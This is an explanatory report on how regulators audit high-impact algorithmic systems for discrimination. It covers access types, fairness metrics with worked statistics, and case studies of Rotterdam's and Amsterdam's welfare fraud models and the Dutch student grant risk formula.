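# How regulators audit deployed AI systems: access to the model compared with data sets and outputs

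## What regulators can ask to see, and how discrimination is measured

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system against criteria fixed in advance. It can cover how the developers built the system, how the system behaves, or both. Regulators increasingly audit high-impact systems, meaning AI or rule-based systems whose outputs affect people's rights, income, health or opportunities, such as those that rank job applicants, price loans or pick out welfare claims for a fraud check. The EU legal term for much the same group is "high-risk". An auditor who wants to know whether such a system discriminates can ask for the model itself, for the data behind it, or for records of what it decided about real people and what happened to them afterwards. These materials differ a good deal in what an auditor can prove with them and in how willingly companies hand them over.

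### One claim, from old data to outcome

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 2,500 people and cannot check every claim for fraud, so it buys a scoring system. The company that builds and sells the system is the provider, and the city, which uses it on people, is the deployer.

The provider starts with 30,000 old claims from other cities, each labelled with the result of an investigation. It trains the model on most of them, uses some to choose between versions (validation) and keeps the rest for a final test. These three sets are the development data. An auditor who obtains them can check who is in them and where the labels came from. If investigators in those cities mostly pursued immigrants, immigrants will make up a large share of the known fraud cases, whatever their true rate of fraud. But the auditor cannot tell from the data how the finished model behaves. Cen and Alur (2024) point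 out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that one data set can produce many different models, depending on the settings and training method, and that these may differ in accuracy and fairness.

An auditor can learn which objectives the developers trained the model to optimize from the provider's documentation of its training choices and the source code that carried them out. These objectives can matter a lot. Around 2017, according to Cen and Alur, one of the objectives in Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor with the training code might have asked about it sooner. However, training code is limited in the same way as data, because many possible models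 are consistent with it.

The finished model takes forty facts about a claimant and returns a score between 0 and 1. The facts don't include ethnic origin, but they do include the result of a language test, which works as a proxy, a variable that carries information about a trait without naming it. An auditor with internal access can inspect the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and follow the calculation. An auditor with query access can only submit chosen inputs and look at the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the common names white-box and black-box access for these two, with intermediate levels between them, and adds "outside-the-box" access for documentation, code, data and the company's own test results. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes between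 access to the decision alone, to the score, and to the logit, the raw number that the model's last step converts into a score.

A claimant named Vera applies. Her score of 0.81 is above the city's threshold of 0.7, so the system flags her. A caseworker reads her file, agrees with the flag, opens an investigation and withholds her payments. Three months later, the investigator finds nothing wrong. The city keeps the forty inputs, the score, the flag, the caseworker's decision and the result of the investigation. These are decision records. An audit that relies on them, or on other outputs the auditor can observe, is an output audit.

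Query access requires a running model but not access to its internals. Decision records require neither, so an auditor could still count whom the model had flagged even if the city deleted it. (Cen and Alur also count the ratings a system gives to real applicants as black-box access, which blurs this practical difference.) With query access, an auditor can resubmit Vera's file with a better language score to see whether the flag disappears, or try kinds of claimant who have not appeared yet. But the auditor has to invent or borrow those claimants, and doesn't learn what the caseworker did or whether the suspicion was right. Decision records include that information for the people the city dealt with, but they don't show how the model would have scored Vera if only her language score had been different. If claimants with poor language scores also tend to have irregular incomes, it may be hard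 to tell from records alone which of the two raised their risk scores. Researchers disagree about which kind of access a regulator needs, and legal rights to each kind vary.

### How a regulator's audit differs from other tests

The provider will probably have tested the system already, with better access than anyone else. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the access each group typically gets. A company's own teams can inspect everything, including the training process. Regulators get partial or full access along with documents and logs, and outside researchers mostly get inputs and outputs. The weakness of a company's own test is that the company chooses what to test and how to measure it, and decides whether anyone else sees the results.

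A regulator chooses its own questions, measures systems against the law and can often compel answers. Britain's competition authority, for example, can demand data and code and summon people to interviews, according to *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators. The Forum stresses that regulators care about the whole process behind a decision, including any human review, and not only about the algorithm. It distinguishes governance audits, which check policies and paperwork; empirical audits, which measure effects from inputs and outputs; and technical audits, which examine data, code and method. In its view, an empirical audit can serve as a first step because it can detect a problem, though it will not usually reveal the cause.

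Before launch, there are no decision records, so assessors have to work with test data and forecasts. Good results at that stage may not hold after launch. In the example, the provider tested the system on claims from other cities, and this city may have more students or recent arrivals.

Caseworkers can also introduce discrimination after a fair score or correct for an unfair one. If the system flags 10% of each of two groups, but caseworkers open an investigation on 60% of the flags in the first group and 80% in the second, the city investigates 6% of the first group and 8% of the second. No test of the model would reveal that difference. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, an Ada Lovelace Institute study of auditing rules, warns more generally that a system which seems free of discrimination in the laboratory may still produce it in a particular setting.

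Updates are a further reason, because some companies retrain their models weekly or even daily, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum notes that earlier performance figures may not hold after retraining. The system can also affect the data it is later trained on. If the city feeds its findings back into training, the groups it investigates most will supply most of the new fraud cases. Vadlamani and colleagues say such feedback loops between people and AI can amplify bias.

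### Direct and indirect discrimination

Whether the city has discriminated is a legal question that depends on protected characteristics, traits such as sex or ethnic origin on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), the EU law on racial equality, defines direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs where one person is treated less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs where an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* uses the same structure for indirect discrimination and applies it to eight characteristics, including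 age, disability, race and sex. Under the Act, whoever applies the rule must show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

If the city's system took ethnic origin as an input and raised the score for it, that would clearly be direct discrimination. The language test is the more realistic worry, and it falls under indirect discrimination. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that this kind is judged by its effects, regardless of intent, but adds that the prohibition offers no clear and easily applicable rule.

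American law has roughly the same pair, called disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate impact has lost much of its federal backing. An executive order in 2025 told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, and on 10 December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal employment regulator's disparate-impact guidelines conflict with Title VII, the part of the Act that covers jobs. The law firm Ogletree Deakins stresses that this opinion does not change Title VII itself.

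### Four measures and the data they need

Auditors need numerical measures of discrimination, but the law mostly does not specify which ones to use. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act leaves this choice to providers, standards and ultimately the interpretation of discrimination law.

The simplest measures compare selection rates, meaning the share of each group that receives a given result, in this case a flag. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, and the impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. Auditors can calculate both from just each person's group and the decision they received. In American hiring, as Groves explains, a ratio below 0.8 conventionally draws extra scrutiny (the "four-fifths rule"). That convention may be losing official support,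 since Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the employment regulator had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review.

For fraud systems, the ratio can pass or fail depending on whether the auditor counts the people who were flagged or those who weren't. If the city flags 10% of one group and 15% of another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.67, well under four fifths. If the auditor counts the people who weren't flagged, the rates are 90% and 85% and the ratio is 0.94, which passes, even though the gap is 5 percentage points in both cases.

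The false positive rate is the share of people with nothing wrong whom the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of real cases that it misses. To compute either error rate, an auditor has to know which of the people the system did not flag were real cases, and a city that investigates only flagged people will not know this. The usual remedy is to investigate a random sample of people regardless of score.

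A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score, such as 0.8, turn out to have broken the rules at the same rate in every group. To check this, the auditor needs each person's score, outcome and group. If only a flag is available, the rough equivalent is to compare the share of flagged people in each group who had broken the rules.

These measures can disagree about the same system. Suppose the city has 2,000 claimants from an ethnic majority and 500 from a minority, and it investigates all of them. It finds 152 rule-breakers in the majority, 80 of whom the system had flagged, and 47 in the minority, 30 of whom the system had flagged.

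| Measure | Majority | Minority | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 200 of 2,000 = 10% | 75 of 500 = 15% | Minority |
| False positive rate (share of rule-abiding people flagged) | 120 of 1,848 = 6.5% | 45 of 453 = 9.9% | Minority |
| False negative rate (share of rule-breakers missed) | 72 of 152 = 47% | 17 of 47 = 36% | Minority rule-breakers, whom the system misses less often |
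| Calibration (share of flags that were right) | 80 of 200 = 40% | 30 of 75 = 40% | Neither |

The provider can correctly say that a flag means the same thing in both groups, and a claimants' association can correctly say that the system is about 1.5 times as likely to flag an innocent member of the minority as an innocent member of the majority. Both claims are true because the groups had broken the rules at different rates, 9.4% in the minority and 7.6% in the majority. For a flag to be right 40% of the time in both groups, and the absence of a flag to be wrong 4% of the time in both, the system has to flag a larger share of the minority, including a larger share of its innocent members.

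The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool was calibrated across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues take the dispute to show that auditors can draw conflicting conclusions from the same data unless someone has specified the fairness criterion.

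Every row of the table also depends on knowing who belongs to which group, which is often the hardest information to get. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that EU data protection law by default forbids companies to process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. As of February 2026, when the paper was written, the AI Act's exception for detecting bias covered development data but not the monitoring of a live system. Consent is an unreliable basis for collecting such data in hiring, because applicants may feel that they cannot refuse. Working with a large European job platform, He and colleagues designed a method in which applicants give their details to an independent third party after they have heard the result of their application. The group figures are then computed cryptographically, without exposing anyone's answers to the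 employer. Cryptography cannot solve the problem that the applicants who agree may be few and untypical.

### How much of a gap is chance

The city's 5-point gap could partly be luck. With a slightly different set of claimants the rates would have come out slightly differently, and the standard error of the gap indicates by how much:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. For the city, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90/2,000 + 0.15 × 0.85/500) = √(0.000045 + 0.000255) = 0.0173, or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. The true difference could still be quite small or rather large.

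Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, which contributes 85% of the sum under the square root, so records of another 10,000 majority claimants would hardly narrow the interval. If the minority had numbered 200, with the same 15% flagged, the interval would have stretched from just below zero to about 10 points, and the auditor could not have ruled out chance.

This is why Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object to the habit of comparing a gap with a fixed threshold, which treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. Their test for large samples is equivalent to the formula above, and they use it only where each group contains at least 30 people with each result. For smaller groups they use a Bayesian method, and they also calculate when a group is too small to test. Where a system gives a bad result to 30% of people overall,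 at least 6 members of a subgroup of 10 must receive it before the test registers a disadvantage. Where the overall figure is 90%, the subgroup needs at least 35 members, all with the bad result. Auditors quickly reach this limit when they combine characteristics, for example to examine older women of one ethnic origin. The obvious remedy is more data, and in simulated audits Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that data and computing power improved estimates of this gap more than deeper access to the model did.

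An auditor who holds the records of every claimant in a given year knows that year's gap between groups exactly. The confidence interval then helps show whether the system would keep treating the groups differently with next year's claimants. It accounts only for chance, so missing records or wrong group labels can mislead an auditor even when the interval is narrow.

A gap that chance cannot explain can have several causes. The minority may more often have irregular income, which does lead to overpayments. The language score may be driving the flags despite having no bearing on fraud, or the old investigations may have been lopsided. The selection rates would be the same in each case, so they cannot show which cause is responsible. Ferrara (2026), in the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, makes this point about legitimate features and adds that a model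 can be biased even when the gap is zero, because it can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another so that the two biases cancel.

Courts judge case by case. According to He and colleagues, a court may find discrimination in a system that looks fair on some metric, and a real disadvantage may be lawful if the deployer can justify it. The Council of the European Union's racial equality directive lets national rules admit statistical evidence of indirect discrimination. Once the person complaining has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. But member states need not shift the burden of proof in this way where the court or authority investigates the facts itself. A regulator in that position may have to find the explanation for the 5-point gap itself, which will take more evidence than two selection rates.

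## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam built systems much like the invented one above, and journalists tested both. In Rotterdam, the journalists obtained the code, the model and its training data. In Amsterdam, they never had individual applicants' records, but they learned what results the model produced for real applicants after the city began using it.

### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

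About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits, and from 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine learning model to help decide which of them to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* for its Rotterdam investigation describes the version that the city used in 2020 and 2021. (Lighthouse Reports is an investigative journalism organisation.)

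The model used 315 variables about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of their current or last relationship and about 20 measures of language. Fifty-four of the variables came from caseworkers' own impressions. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports that the Pulitzer Center republished, shows how crude some of the variables were. A general comment field was coded as 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if it was blank, so praise for someone's motivation had the same effect as a complaint about it.

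The model contained 500 decision trees. Each tree was a branching series of yes-or-no questions, where each answer determined the next question and, after at most nine questions, the person was assigned a number. Each new tree corrected for the errors of the earlier ones, and the model combined the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Because later questions depend on earlier answers, the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's.

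Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients by score, treated the top 10% as high risk and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Some only had to hand over documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. People could lose part of their benefits or face large repayment demands because of small errors.

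### How the journalists got access

Journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the material. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. The city first sent the source code, a list of variables with their relative importance, its performance evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. It released the model file later, when it faced a possible court case.

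Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The web file behind those charts contained the actual records of 12,707 people, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said that this "should not have happened" and asked the journalists to delete the records, which they decided to do only after publication. The records gave the variables for each person but not what the investigators had found.

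The journalists published their results in March 2023. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after critical reports from its own auditors, so some later accounts are wrong to suggest that the journalists ended its use. Feathers, in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, counts six years from the system's launch until the public fully knew how it worked. A regulator that can compel disclosure should need much less time.

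### Two tests on the same records

The journalists first ran all 12,707 records through the model unchanged. They selected the highest-scoring 10%, as the city did, and compared the share of each group selected. Comparing these selection rates can reveal a gap between groups but doesn't explain it. For example, women might score higher than men simply because the women in the records were younger.

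For the second test, a changed-trait test, the journalists made two copies of the data set. They made everybody a man in one copy and a woman in the other, left the other variables alone, and ran both copies through the model. Each person then had two scores, which could differ only because of the sex variable. For traits with more than two values, such as the number of children, the journalists made a copy for each value. Some variables have to change together, because a record cannot list someone as childless and also as having two children. The journalists found more than 130 rules of this kind by reading the source code and studying the data.

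| Trait | Records as they were | Only this trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women scored about 0.01 higher on average | Women scored almost 0.02 higher and were 1.25 times as likely as men to be above the line |
| Dutch language requirement | People who had not passed were almost twice as likely to be above the line as people who had | Not having passed made people more than 1.5 times as likely to be above the line as having passed 720 days earlier |
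| Parenthood | Parents were above the line at almost 1.7 times the overall rate | With one child, people were above the line at 1.09 times the overall rate |

The gap between women and men grew when the journalists isolated the effect of sex. Being a woman raised the score, but other characteristics more common among women, perhaps better Dutch, lowered it. The journalists also ran both tests on artificial records that imitated the real ones. In the first test, men were slightly more likely than women to be above the line, but the second still showed that being a woman raised the score. An auditor who only counted flags in that data would have missed the problem or concluded that the system disadvantaged men.

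The gap for parents shrank in the changed-trait test because most of it came from variables that tend to accompany having children, such as having been in a relationship. Parents are just as likely to be investigated whether the gap comes from these variables or from parenthood itself. The changed-trait test is good evidence of direct discrimination because it isolates the effect of the trait. The first test matters more for indirect discrimination, because the changed-trait test holds all the proxies constant and so understates the disadvantage.

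The language results concern a proxy. When the journalists changed all the proficiency variables together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be above the line as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people as high risk by language as indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. But nobody measured the gap between ethnic groups themselves. Nationally, 51% of people on municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background and 9% a Western one, and Rotterdam refused to give its own figures. (In the audit of Dutch student grant checks, national statistics filled a gap of this kind.)

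### Combined profiles

The journalists also changed several traits at once. Mothers with money problems were almost three times as likely to be above the line as men with the opposite characteristics. When the journalists changed everyone's data to describe a migrant mother, more than 26% were above the line, over five times the share when they changed it to describe a single Dutch man.

WIRED's article follows one such change step by step. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranks 16,815th out of 30,000. A higher number means a higher risk, and people ranked from about 27,000 upward risk investigation. Changing the profile's gender to female adds 4,542 places. Having two children adds 2,134, being single after a long relationship adds 3,267, and having trouble paying bills adds 1,959. The resulting rank is 28,717, high enough to risk investigation.

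These figures have limitations. The journalists did not have the city's real ranking, so they simulated 30,000 scores from the mean and spread the city gave them. In a model like this, the number of places each change adds also depends on the order of the changes. The journalists built the profiles partly from traits they already knew raised the score, so the fivefold difference is between two extremes, not between typical migrants and typical Dutch people. Some altered records may describe very rare kinds of people, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The artificial records mostly gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

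### Which findings needed the model

The changed-trait test required running the model but not looking inside it. Query access would have been enough if the auditor also had realistic profiles to submit. Such profiles are hard to create with 315 variables and 130 rules about how they fit together, which is why the leaked records mattered so much.

The first test required the model only because the city had not released any scores. With decision records, an auditor could have counted who was in the top 10%. That count would have been better because it would have covered the people the city ranked, whereas the journalists had to use people the city had already investigated. Scores in that group tend to be higher than among recipients in general, so the exact shares above do not apply to the whole city.

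An auditor could have seen from the training data alone that the model had almost no examples of young people to learn from, which was a serious flaw. According to Lighthouse Reports, the data included 52 people under 27, but would have included about 880 if it had matched the city's welfare population. Age was also by far the most important variable in the model. The changed-trait test was needed to show what the model had learned from those 52 cases. In that test, changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the youngest scoring highest.

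Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone who compared the list of variables with the history of Dutch welfare policy could have identified the bias before launch. There is some support for this in *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's Court of Audit. It warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and produce biased outcomes, two years before the journalists published their tests. Reading a list also takes little effort and requires no personal data.

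But a list of variables cannot give the size or direction of an effect. The city's importance scores, 100 for age and 9.9 for sex, don't show whether the model rates women or men as higher risk. The list is more useful for checking an attempted fix. Van Schie and colleagues' table shows that in 2021 the city removed sex and several language variables but kept the number of children and the mother's age when her first child was born. The mother's age presumably still carries a good deal of information about sex.

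The source code included a script for checking whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status. The handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had never run it. Officials say they ran similar tests, which found some groups over-represented among the highest scores, and that they changed the selection of variables four times before giving up. In the year the city suspended the model, the councillor responsible, Richard Moti, still said there was "no bias in both the input and output". An auditor could find the check in the code but would need the city's own account or its logs to establish whether anyone had used it.

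### What full access could not settle

The city refused to give the journalists the results of its investigations. Without them, the journalists could not tell whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often, and they could not calculate error rates or calibration for any group.

Even with the results, they would have faced a harder problem, which researchers call selective labels. A city learns the truth only about the people it investigates, and it does not choose all of them at random. Rotterdam picked some people at random, investigated others after anonymous tips, and sometimes investigated everyone in a category, such as all the men in one postcode area.

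Suppose a city has 1,000 male and 1,000 female claimants, and 10% of each group have broken the rules. The city investigates 100 men chosen at random and 100 women reported by neighbours. Half of the neighbours' tips are right.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers among all claimants | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Rule-breakers among those investigated | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
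| Rule-breakers among the rest, whom nobody checks | 90 of 900 (10%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |

A model trained on these 200 investigations will treat women as five times as risky as men. An auditor who tests it on similar records will find it accurate, because half of the women it flags did break the rules. Once the city applies it to everyone, only one in ten of the women it flags will have broken them. Inspecting the model's parameters would not reveal the problem either, because the model has correctly learned the pattern in its data. The city can fix this by investigating some women at random as well.

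The city's own project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), shows how distorted the development data was. Investigators had found irregularities in 50% to 60% of the people in it, compared with 10% to 25% in earlier random samples. An irregularity meant any case that ended with the city reclaiming money or changing or stopping the benefit, so honest mistakes counted as well as fraud.

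The city ran one good test of accuracy. In 2017, it investigated 151 people with high scores and 101 people chosen at random, without telling the investigators which group each person was in. It stopped or reclaimed benefits for 40.4% of the first group and 30.7% of the second. The standard error formula above gives a range of about −2 to 22 percentage points for that gap, so chance could explain it. The city stopped benefits altogether for 22.5% of the high scorers and 8.9% of the others, a difference that is much less likely to be due to chance. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the later version's performance for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". The 2017 results suggest that at least the early version was somewhat better than random guessing.

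In the same pilot, women made up 43.7% of the high scorers but 53.4% of all recipients, so the 2017 version seems to have selected men more often. This is compatible with the later tests because the city retrained the model every year, and about 30% of the variables had changed by 2020. An audit of one version is therefore weak evidence about the others. All 151 high scorers had been investigated before, compared with 41% of recipients overall. This is consistent with the model having partly learned whom the city tends to investigate, but does not prove it.

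Rotterdam accepted the journalists' overall findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. It conceded that such a model could never be entirely free of bias and that the Dutch language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) describes a planned replacement that would be trained only on data from people the city had picked at random. This deals directly with the problem of selective labels, but most people checked at random have done nothing wrong, roughly four in five in Rotterdam.

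### Amsterdam tries to build a fair one

Amsterdam began designing a system called Smart Check in 2019. It screened new welfare applicants, not existing recipients. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a much more careful project than Rotterdam's. The model used 15 variables, such as the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, age and nationality, along with likely proxies such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose calculations are fairly easy to follow.

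The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city had judged more than half of the cases in this data worth investigating, whereas its caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the judgements in the training data were partly subjective.

Amsterdam chose to measure fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. (The false positive rate divides by the innocent members only.) The city wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly across groups. The measure is also practical for auditors, because they need to know the truth only about the people the system flagged, whom a city investigates anyway.

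The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* for the Amsterdam investigation reports that people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and that people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The model had no access to nationality, so its 15 variables must have carried some of that information. The city also took the unusual step of measuring bias among its caseworkers, and found the opposite bias.

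To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the data. The gap nearly disappeared. From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications.

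| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| Original model, before launch | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Corrected model, before launch | Roughly equal | Gap against men remained |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

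The pilot also fell short of the city's aims to carry out fewer investigations and have a higher share of them be justified. The number of investigations rose, and the share that were justified barely changed.

### How far Amsterdam supports auditing after launch

Results for live applicants showed that Amsterdam's model was unfair by nationality, though it had seemed fair in tests before launch. The city would have kept the model if it had relied on those tests. An auditor could have calculated the live results from decision records, without access to the model. This case is probably the best evidence from either city for auditing systems in use.

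The result is not conclusive, because the published account gives the differences without margins of error and 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. The 95% confidence interval for that gap would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so the gap might be due to chance. If the shares had been 30% and 36.6%, which is also a 22% difference, the interval would have been 2.0 to 11.2 points and chance would be a poor explanation. The reversal may therefore be partly noise, especially for smaller groups.

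In live use, the model flagged too many people and its bias flipped. The city could have fixed the over-flagging by raising the threshold of 0.56, but that would not explain the change in bias. Lighthouse Reports had several versions of the model and still could not explain it. The applicants were new and the checks now had real consequences, so more than one thing had changed since the earlier test.

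The tests before launch were also useful, because they revealed the original bias before anyone could lose money over it. It makes sense to keep those tests and then test again on live cases, in a pilot small enough to stop.

Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent it their code. Officials ran the tests and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement. The totals divided applicants in eight ways, including by parenthood, which the city had not examined. Parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the correction for nationality had widened that gap.

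The method required the journalists to trust Amsterdam's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. A regulator could rely less on the city's figures by sending its own staff to run the code. Totals for one trait at a time also cannot show what happens to people with several traits, such as migrant mothers, who fared worst in Rotterdam. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality might leave this kind of bias in place.

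In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a system with so much bias. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city's council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the whole idea since 2022. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that better fairness figures would not have answered.

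A city spokesperson added that national law limits what Amsterdam can do because it obliges municipalities to punish people and creates distrust. The city has gone back to using caseworkers, who by its own measurements wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. It promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

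## Dutch student grant checks, examined through decision records and national statistics

Auditors were able to measure the gap between ethnic groups in Dutch student grant checks by combining the agency's decision records with data from the national statistics office. Nobody measured the equivalent gap in Rotterdam's fraud scores.

The Dutch agency DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students get it by registering at an address where they don't live. From 2012 to 2023, DUO scored every recipient for risk, staff chose whom to check, and inspectors visited those students at home. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that inspectors visited almost 27,000 students in total and that almost 10,000 were accused.

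### A rule with three ingredients

DUO used a fixed formula with no machine learning in it. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give it in full:

risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education (MBO 1-2), 1.1 for the higher levels (MBO 3-4), 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points ran from 5 to 120, with more for younger students and for those registered close to their parents. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for certain combinations of a student's current age and age at registration. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk, and 80 or more as very high.

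With the adjustment at zero, an 18-year-old MBO 1-2 student living 800 metres from home scored 1.2 × 100 = 120. The same student living 60 kilometres from home scored 24. An 18-year-old university student living 800 metres from home scored 80, which was still very high, so distance mattered far more than education. If DUO did not know the distance, the score was 0 and the risk category was "unknown".

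The formula did not include ethnic origin, and there was a plausible reason for each factor it used. A student who moves very close to their parents has a less obvious need for a second home. DUO reasoned that vocational students rarely had to leave home because there were so many vocational colleges, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background*.

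DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias, to examine the process. The foundation concluded in *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) that the formula made no direct distinction by migration background or any other protected characteristic. It also checked the formula's three factors, distance, age and education, against random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Some distances were clearly related to misuse of the grant, education was related to it in only one of the two years, and age had no clear link. But the samples contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, so the check could easily have missed a real link.

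### Matching through the statistics office

DUO did not record students' migration background, so the early evidence was indirect. In 2023, lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had represented against DUO had a migration background. The proportion was alarming, but students who hire a lawyer may differ from the others DUO checked. The consulting firm PwC, working for the education ministry, then compared migration figures by postcode but could not say with certainty whether DUO had treated equal cases equally.

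Statistics Netherlands already had data on where students and their parents were born, so nobody had to guess origin from names or addresses. According to Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination*, DUO sent the statistics office each student's citizen service number, education, age and distance from their parents, along with the risk category, whether staff had selected the student, the result of the check and any appeal. Statistics Netherlands matched these records to its own data and counted the students in each group.

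Statistics Netherlands released only totals for 1,401 groups, rounded to the nearest ten and leaving out very small groups. The auditors could see how many high-risk students selected for a check had a non-European background, but not any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses these totals, which arrived in May 2024, almost eleven months after the first press reports.

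The method protects privacy well, but the auditors have to decide in advance which totals to request. If they later want to know whether living with relatives explains a gap, they need another round of matching. They also depend on DUO having extracted the right records, which Algorithm Audit says it cannot guarantee. The figures count students as Dutch if they and both parents were born in the Netherlands, so the auditors cannot use them to see how DUO treated the grandchildren of migrants.

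### What the score and the staff contributed

The most complete data is from 2014, when students at every level could still receive the grant. Of the 248,650 recipients, 22.0% had a non-European migration background, 6.3% a European migration background and 71.7% a Dutch background. The ratios below come from Algorithm Audit, and the approximate percentages are calculated from its totals.

| Stage in 2014 | Non-European background | Dutch background | Ratio |
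|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as high risk | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Selected by staff for a check | 3.2% | 0.5% | 6.2 |
| Visited at home, no misuse found | 1.3% | 0.4% | 3.0 |

(Algorithm Audit gives 2,810 selected students in one place and about 3,180 in another, perhaps because some visits never took place. The ratio is about the same either way.)

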